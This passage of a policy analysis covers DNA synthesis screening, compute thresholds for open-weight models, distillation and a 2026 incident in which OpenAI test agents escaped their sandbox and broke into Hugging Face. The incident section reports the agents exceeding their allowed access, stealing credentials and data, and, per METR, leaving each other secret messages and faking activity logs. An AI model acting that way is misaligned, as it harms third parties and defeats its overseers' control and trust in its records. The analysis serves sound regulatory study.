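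### Screening orders for DNA

If a design is harmless until someone makes it, a government can regulate its production. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers, who can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. The object of regulation is then the sale of synthetic DNA, whether or not the buyer used an AI model such as Evo 2. Screening also works against tools that are already public, which rules for developers cannot recall.

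*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models, biological data, biological tools and DNA synthesis as separate points of control. American policy has advanced furthest on DNA synthesis. The 2023 executive order led to a screening framework as well as the compute threshold, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

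According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas under the old framework suppliers largely vouched for themselves.

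The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. They may run a job only if approved screening software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under set conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The full policy takes effect in October 2027.

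The policy's main gap is that its duties depend on federal funding, so a private company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can buy from a supplier that screens nothing. NTI adds that responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. Because the policy is an executive measure, a later president can also change it, as happened with the compute threshold.

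Two bipartisan bills could close the gap. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which would make screening and customer checks compulsory for suppliers. H.R. 10197 is its House counterpart. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. It hopes this will happen early in the next Congress, so the requirement will not exist before 2027.

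Screening has unusually broad support for a rule of this kind. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes this to concern about national security in both parties and to suppliers who want the requirement in law. Hopkins acknowledges that industry support also carries a risk, because companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. American law does not directly reach foreign suppliers, but Hopkins expects many to adopt screening if they need it to sell in the United States. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on similar measures.

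AI is also making screening harder. Most screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but an AI tool can propose a sequence that looks different and may work the same way. According to Zakaria, Microsoft researchers showed that AI-generated versions of harmful proteins could get past the software that suppliers used, which prompted better detection methods. Teran reports criticism that S. 3741 relies too heavily on similarity. The proposed alternative, predicting what a sequence would do, requires good biological models.

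This weakens the claim that governments can regulate DNA orders and ignore the models. NIST cannot test screening software against AI-designed sequences unless it knows what the latest tools can produce. That is a reason to study the tools, as the RAND observatory plans to do, but not necessarily to license them. Screening remains the better first step because it places duties on a fairly small number of suppliers and leaves researchers free to use any model.

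### Controlling the data

A government could also restrict the data that a dangerous model would need. Epoch AI believes that data limits progress in biology more than compute does. If so, restricting that data might hold back the most worrying abilities without affecting other research.

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. When Brixi and colleagues tested the model on viruses that infect people, its scores did not correlate with how well mutated viral proteins functioned. When testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. The model still performed well on human genes, so the developers had removed one ability without ruining the rest.

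The protection may not last, however. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a particular task could get around it, and because the weights are public, they cannot stop anyone from trying. Leaving data out of one model does little if the same data remain freely available, so a developer's voluntary choice is no substitute for a rule about the data.

Such a rule would have drawbacks. In Epoch AI's survey, 38 models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, mostly for work on pathogens. People who track outbreaks and design vaccines would be among those who lose access to data like these. More secrecy could also make oversight harder. Teran observes that companies increasingly build their best tools on private data and keep them in-house, which may prevent some misuse but leaves outsiders knowing less about what the tools can do.

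The US government has some leverage over biological data because it funds much of the research that produces it. According to Teran, a November 2025 executive order on advancing AI in biology already requires "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for outside collaborators. Such conditions cannot restrict access to sequences that have been on public servers for years. They make more sense for future experiments, especially new measurements of how changes in a dangerous pathogen affect its behaviour.

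## Small and open-weight models below the thresholds

Biological models fall outside the frontier laws partly because they are specialised. Some general-purpose models also fall below the thresholds, although they write, program and reason almost as well as the market leaders. Many of these have open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

### Two open models under the EU threshold

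DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters, out of 1 trillion in total, and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

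C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same totals and is confident in both. Each model's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 3% of the threshold in California and New York.

If Kimi K2 had used all its parameters for every token, training it would have taken 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times the EU threshold. Epoch AI observes that a mixture-of-experts model usually beats a dense model with the same number of active parameters but loses to one with the same total. Kimi K2 is therefore probably more capable than a dense 32-billion-parameter model, although it took no more compute to train.

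### The leading open models of 2026

The leading open models of 2026 come closer to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and at least one has probably crossed it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April, took 9.7 × 10^24, only 3% below the threshold. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30%, so DeepSeek could honestly have reported a total on either side.

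Kimi K3 followed in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. By the standard formula, K3 exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion it used for K2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute implies that DeepSeek used about 33 trillion tokens. Training K3 on that many tokens would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

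Other strong open models are well below the threshold. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) has 23 billion active parameters and would need about 72 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. It still beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks, but did worse on expert-level science.

None of these models is likely to reach the American threshold. Even K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

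### Better training methods

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and DeepSeek-V3 scores 133. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as much as DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later. This pair implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.9 a year.

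Other pairs imply faster progress. Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, scored slightly below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but used about a fiftieth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, released five months after GPT-5, scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 with roughly an eleventh of the compute. But the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and a comparison of two models can mislead if one developer prepared its model for the tests.

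Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K3 is lower. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts the overall gain in scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times over K2, released a year earlier. Part of the gain comes from how the model processes text. In a standard design, each token is compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Three-quarters of K3's layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work in those layers. K3 also divides its parameters among 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. Better training data and procedures account for some of the rest.

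If training methods became 2.5 times more efficient every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in December 2023 could be matched with about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. So although a fixed threshold covers more models each year, the models just below it also become more capable.

Better methods do not necessarily help small developers catch up, because large ones can use them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that efficiency is unlikely to make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute.

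### Distillation

Distillation helps smaller developers more, because they can benefit from a model that somebody else paid to train. Counterpoint Research, a consultancy, describes how DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write step-by-step solutions and then fine-tuned six smaller open models on them. Four of the six came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

One was Qwen2.5 32B, which has about 33 billion parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the ordinary version scored 47% and the distilled one 62%, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. The fine-tuning would then have taken:

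C ≈ 6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimates for smaller Qwen2.5 models imply about 18 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba used the same number for the 32B model, the original training took about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and distillation added about 0.02% to that.

The difference would barely show up in compute counted by the EU's method. The method includes the compute R1 used to write the solutions, but 4 billion tokens would take R1 only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. It excludes the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1, though much of the ability came from that training.

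Distillation has limits, and they are clearest in very small models:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but less than half its score in science. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold, but not tenfold, and can cut it much further for a narrow skill, though it calls the evidence patchy. The narrow savings matter more for a law on dangerous abilities, because an attacker may need only one skill.

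Developers can also distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges K3 "somewhat distilled" and expects it to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

### Compression

Compression reduces the memory needed to run a trained model, so people without a data centre can use it. It does not reduce the compute used in training, so it cannot bring a model below a compute threshold.

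The usual way to shrink a model is quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 500 at 4 bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, to work at 4 bits, so it loses little or no quality. InfoQ (2025) reports that the developer Awni Hannun ran it on two Apple desktop computers at about 15 tokens a second.

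Willison (2026) reports that by March 2026 someone was running Kimi K2.5 on a single Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, at about 1.7 tokens a second. At that speed, an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than eight hours. That is too slow for a chatbot but might not deter someone who needs only a few answers and does not want a company to see the questions.

### How far open models lag behind

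In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far models that run on consumer hardware lag behind the best models. With 4-bit compression, the largest model that would fit on one gaming chip costing under $2,500 had about 40 billion parameters. Epoch fitted one trend line to the best models of that size and another to the best models of any size, then measured the distance between them. The average lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six months on a composite index and twelve months in users' ratings.

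Epoch AI found that, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, open models of any size were on average four months behind closed models. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when no closed model was significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag would be six months.

Both figures probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Mowshowitz's median guess for Kimi K3's lag is six months. Even an eight-month lag is short compared with the time legislators take to change a threshold.

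### The EU's open-source exemptions

The EU exempts developers of open-source models from several duties, including documenting the model for regulators and for the firms that build on it. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, according to the European Commission. Epoch AI classifies the original Kimi K2 as open with restricted use, and InfoQ notes that its licence requires large commercial users to credit the model publicly. Epoch AI classifies Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as unrestricted, so these newer models are more likely to qualify.

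The Commission justifies the exemptions on the grounds that open models support research and are already transparent. This is only partly convincing. If Birch builds its recruitment tool on an exempt model, it can inspect and test the model freely, which it could not do with Alder's. But Birch cannot learn from the weights how the developer selected its data or which tests the model failed, and it has no right to demand that information.

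If K3 exceeds 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot loses these exemptions unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk.

### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's one-third rule, most people who adapt models for ordinary purposes do not become providers of a new model. Those whose changes use more than a third of the original training compute do become providers, but they only have to document their changes and the added data.

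DeepSeek improved Qwen2.5 32B considerably through distillation, but it would not have become the provider of a new model under this rule. The threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times what the distillation used.

The same is true of harmful changes. Suppose someone fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on 10 million tokens of examples in which a model helps with requests that it should refuse. That takes:

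C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^7) ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP

This training would take about four hours on one A100 chip at half its peak speed, though the model would need several chips to hold it. If the training succeeds, the model behaves very differently. But the person does not become its provider, because that would require a third of the original compute, or training on about 5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek has no new duty either, since it did not make the change. Criminal law may still apply to whoever uses the altered model, and the AI Act's rules on systems apply if someone sells it for a listed use.

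Some companies do enough training to make the rule relevant. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a post that Willison quotes, Moonshot described this work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training". If Cursor used more than about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of K2.5's estimated compute, it would be the provider of a new model in the EU.

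### Other rules for altered and distilled models

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that this rule would have applied only when the original model was above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could apparently have fine-tuned a smaller model heavily without the extra compute counting.

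*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes counting fine-tuning toward a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one step or several. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Error varies by about 1% by chance, so a fall of 2% is the smallest reliable sign of improvement. The compute must then grow by a factor of:

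0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which the proposal rounds up to 15%. The method sensibly separates ordinary fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, from fine-tuning so extensive that it amounts to retraining. But it is based on general improvement, and a model can gain a dangerous skill or lose its safeguards without improving in general. A 15% rule would not have covered either the distilled Qwen model or the altered DeepSeek-V3.

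The same work suggests that regulators should allow for distillation cutting training compute by up to a factor of ten. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as if it had used 2 × 10^25. But a single factor would be too strict for some models and too lenient for others, because the saving varies. In one comparison distillation saved 60% of the compute, while another small model was trained with a fiftieth of the compute used for its teacher.

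The distilled-model clause in New York's original RAISE Act avoided this problem with a $5 million cost test. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Kimi K2.5's training compute would have cost about $21 million, so it could have met the test if Moonshot had distilled it from a frontier model. New York would have had to prove the distillation, and a developer that copied a competitor's outputs is unlikely to admit it.

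The clause would also have missed DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, because R1 was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP and so was not a frontier model. Even for covered models, the Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The clause would probably have worked best for small models that large American companies distil from their own large ones. It would still have been useful there, since those companies know which models they distilled.

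### Whether models behind the leaders add serious risk

Some researchers think a compute threshold should leave most of these models out. Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025) for the European Commission's research service. They recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better methods make it increasingly hard to match a compute figure to a fixed level of ability.

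The safety argument for this approach is reasonable. If new dangers appear first in the most advanced models and open models follow several months later, software companies and governments have those months to prepare.

However, the delay helps only if they use it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarised an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber abilities, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

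Better closed models do not make those attacks less dangerous to someone with an outdated browser. The developer of a closed model can also watch for such requests and close an attacker's account, while nobody can do this for a model running on a private computer. However, Firefox's developers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which would protect users from attackers with any model. The experiment is good evidence that models less capable than the leading ones can add serious risk, but weaker evidence that a compute threshold is the best way to reduce it.

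In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other companies signed an open letter supporting open models and urging Congress not to restrict them prematurely, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Several signatories sell chips or computing services that people use to run open models, so they also have a commercial interest.

### What a lower threshold would cover

Opponents of a lower threshold warn that it would burden thousands of harmless projects. Counterpoint Research reports more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family alone. A rule that treated every adapted model as new would be unworkable, and most of those projects are probably harmless.

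But a lower threshold does not have to cover adaptations. If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold to 10^24 FLOP and kept the one-third rule, it would also cover more than a dozen of the open models in Epoch AI's data, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Most of their developers are well-funded companies that could afford to test the models.

The problem gets worse at lower thresholds. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese research model with 8.59 billion parameters, trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would give the model's researchers the same duties as a large company, even though their model is far behind the leading ones.

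Training compute is also a poor way to rank models at this level. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, was trained with 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and scores 113 on Epoch AI's index. Gemma 2 9B was trained with 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and scores 120. A threshold of 5 × 10^23 would cover the older, weaker model and miss the stronger one. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 might therefore be defensible, but below that a regulator would do better to test models for specific dangerous abilities and designate the few that have them.

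### Duties after publication

Some of the EU's duties for systemic risk become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which probably exceeds the threshold, is an example. Moonshot could test the model and assess its risks before publication. Afterwards, it can still report serious incidents, but it cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers. Protecting the weights from theft makes little sense when anyone can download them. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the order would not delete existing copies.

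The timing of K3's release also left regulators little chance to act. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. A longer interval between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights would give outsiders time to test it while the developer could still withdraw it.

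Some duties could still apply to other companies. Few people have the equipment to run a model of K3's size at full speed, so most will use it through a hosting service. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, an expert named Chan expects large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3, which would make outside companies' computers part of its distribution system. A law could require those platforms to monitor for misuse and block dangerous customers, much as developers of closed models do. These controls would reach most ordinary users and many careless criminals, but not an attacker willing to run the model slowly without a hosting service and wait eight hours for an answer.

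## Unreleased models: the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has little control over how people use them. A rule that applies only from publication can also start too late, because a model may do harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it is unclear whether the EU's rules for models covered it.

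### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no internet access, and turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents escaped on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to their test tasks and went looking for them, although OpenAI had not told them to attack another company.

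Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, collected internal credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attacker altered public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible.

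OpenAI found evidence of its involvement on 20 July, a week after the attack, and announced it the next day. It had missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal server, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity brought that server down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, added some protections and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the escape.

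Only a small number of employees used the prototype, which was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. The prototype did most of the damage, but agents running on Sol also took part. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and others copied private data. OpenAI stopped all use of the prototype on 25 July.

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, when its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

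### The EU definitions in order

A prototype as large as Sol very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so it probably meets the compute threshold for the EU's strictest tier. The Act's definitions could still exclude it in several other ways.

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 excludes models used solely for research, development or prototyping before a developer places them on the market, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes. OpenAI calls its model an internal-only research prototype, which is almost the wording of the exclusion. If the exclusion applies, the model is not legally a general-purpose model, however capable it is.

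The exclusion ends when the developer places the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under Article 3(9), this must be part of a commercial activity, though it can be free of charge. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers does not supply it to anyone in the ordinary sense.

A company can bring an AI system under the Act by putting it into service, including for its own use. The Act has no matching trigger for general-purpose models, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, accepts that this leaves some doubt about whether the Act covers their internal use.

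The Act's two research exclusions could also apply. Article 2(6), on scientific research, covers only models and systems developed and put into service solely for that purpose. It is doubtful that a commercial laboratory's models qualify if its research leads to products. Article 2(8), on testing before release, fits OpenAI's evaluation well.

Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather reliable data. The agents did end up in the real world, but their accidental escape is hard to describe as such a trial.

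| Step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Research prototype |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model (Article 3) | Yes | Probably not, because of the exclusion for prototypes |
| Placed on the EU market | Yes, if OpenAI was already offering it there | Only if internal use counts |
| Exempt as scientific research (Article 2(6)) | No | Doubtful |
| Exempt as testing before release (Article 2(8)) | No, if it was already on the market | Probably |

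The duties to assess systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents apply only to general-purpose models. If the prototype was not one, OpenAI had none of these duties for it.

### The case for covering in-house models

Some lawyers think the Act covers more than this. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still be subject to the Act. Andrš considers this especially important for AI systems that help build their own successors, since much of that work happens in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would cover internal use, along with the objections to them.

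The best support for this view comes from the European Commission's guidelines. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, they count a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. For example, according to Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, the Act covers a model that a financial firm's staff use to work out investment recommendations for clients, even though the clients never use it themselves, but it doesn't cover a model that only helps a company's employees draft internal reports.

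An AI developer's in-house models fall between these examples. If Alder used an unreleased model to write most of the code for its chatbot, the model would arguably be essential to a product that Alder sells. OpenAI's prototype is a weaker case, because in July OpenAI was testing it and was not using it to provide a service. The intrusion may have affected the rights of people whose private data the agents copied, but the guidelines concern what a company uses a model for, and OpenAI was not using the prototype to process that data.

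A second argument relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent is usually a system as well as a model, and putting a system into service includes the developer's own use, so a model could fall under the Act without being supplied to anyone. Apollo Research supports part of this argument by reading Article 2(8) as exempting only the period before any deployment, internal or external. Even on that reading, a company that runs an agent only to measure its abilities has probably not deployed it yet. The Act also requires the developer's own use to take place in the EU, which would be a problem for the argument if OpenAI ran the agents on American computers.

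The Commission's rule that a developer's further training belongs to the same model's lifecycle offers another route. If OpenAI had made the prototype by retraining a model already on sale in the EU, it could hardly argue that the prototype was a separate, unreleased model. This could matter because developers often train several versions from one base. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model seized control of parts of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says that model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next model for release, but had different later training.

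These arguments are strong for an in-house model that does real work and fairly weak for one that is only being tested. The Commission could make this clearer by stating when testing ends and internal use begins.

### Why this incident was probably reportable

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion.

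GPT-5.6 Sol is the simplest basis for a duty to report, because OpenAI could not claim it was only a prototype once it was on sale in the EU. Turning off the filters does not change this, because the trained model stays the same, and the Commission has said that a model with good filters still poses a systemic risk.

This makes the duty depend partly on luck. If OpenAI had tested the prototype alone, the damage to Hugging Face could have been almost the same, because the prototype carried out the main attack. But OpenAI could have argued that no model covered by the Act was involved. The more a developer separates its research models from its products, the stronger that argument becomes.

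The definition of a serious incident could also leave out later cases. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion that exposes personal data may well qualify. An incident in which agents escaped but the company caught them before they harmed anyone probably wouldn't qualify, although regulators would have good reason to know about it.

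### The Commission's inquiries

In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not publicly threatened a recall over specific incidents before. A recall would not affect a prototype that is not on the market, but the Commission could threaten to recall Sol to make OpenAI change how it tests.

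The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. It had decided that the documents the companies published voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts consulted for Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) doubted that the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, because both companies' incidents happened during testing.

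The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption for research. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson who said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

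That theory is easier to defend if the case concerns Sol. OpenAI must assess whether Sol could carry out cyberattacks or escape human control, and running Sol with reduced safeguards in a sandbox with known weaknesses is evidence about how well OpenAI did this. OpenAI must also protect Sol and the hardware it runs on. OpenAI could still challenge a fine on timing, because the duties already applied in July but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August.

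### Why use-based rules did not help

The incident involved no use on the EU's high-risk list. The critical infrastructure entry covers AI that serves as a safety component in running such infrastructure, not AI that attacks a company's servers. The list also does not include measuring a model's hacking ability. The practices banned by Article 5 do not include breaking into computers.

The chain of responsibility that use-based rules rely on was also missing. OpenAI trained the models, set up the agents and ran the test itself. It had no customer who could have read the instructions, supervised the output or reported a fault. Hugging Face had no relationship with the agents before they attacked it. Colorado's act would not have applied because nobody used the agents to make a decision about a person. Texas bans AI developed with the intent to encourage crime, but OpenAI had no such intent.

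Perault's argument that existing law already punishes most misuse also applies poorly to this intrusion. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that a foreign state that had deliberately done the same thing would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. That law generally requires a person to have gained access intentionally, and no person seems to have intended this. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but it can only compensate the victim afterwards.

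Rules on use also tend to assume that a product is most dangerous once customers have it. In this case the released product was probably safer than the system being tested. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial service would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them in the test.

### Internal use in California's SB 53

Unlike the EU definitions, those in SB 53 do not depend on a model being on the market. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a large enough model, so California avoids the main problem with the EU definitions. Three of California's rules also cover what large developers do with models in-house.

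A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" in-house, but the law does not define that word. OpenAI could argue that the use of a prototype by a few researchers was not extensive.

The second rule requires developers to send the state regular summaries of internal risks. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, quotes the rule, which covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use and lets the developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one. A company that has made no assessment therefore has nothing to summarise. Even a candid quarterly summary might have arrived too late, because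 only 46 days passed between the warning of 26 May and the first attack on Hugging Face's servers.

These summaries were originally meant for the public. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cover only incidents that cause actual harm.

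The third rule, the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, would have given OpenAI until 4 August. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

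Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the incident against each part of that category.

The first requirement is that the agents deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The case for deception is stronger now. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research organisation METR later found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

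The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. KQED's report that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is probably too broad. The test was meant to draw out hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI did not design the test to make the models deceive their developer or attack a real company.

The incident is most likely to fail the last requirement, a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider a limited theft of data far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute, although the incident showed that agents can break into a company without human direction, which is plainly relevant to future disasters. The state reached the same result. Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not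 meet the threshold" for a report.

### Illinois and the possible repairs

Illinois's SB 315 was not yet in force in July, and it probably would not have required a report either, because it defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's and New York's laws. Under SB 315, the state would also receive information from assessments of internal use, but Arnold and Llerena criticise limits on sharing this information because it would have little value if it stayed in one Illinois agency.

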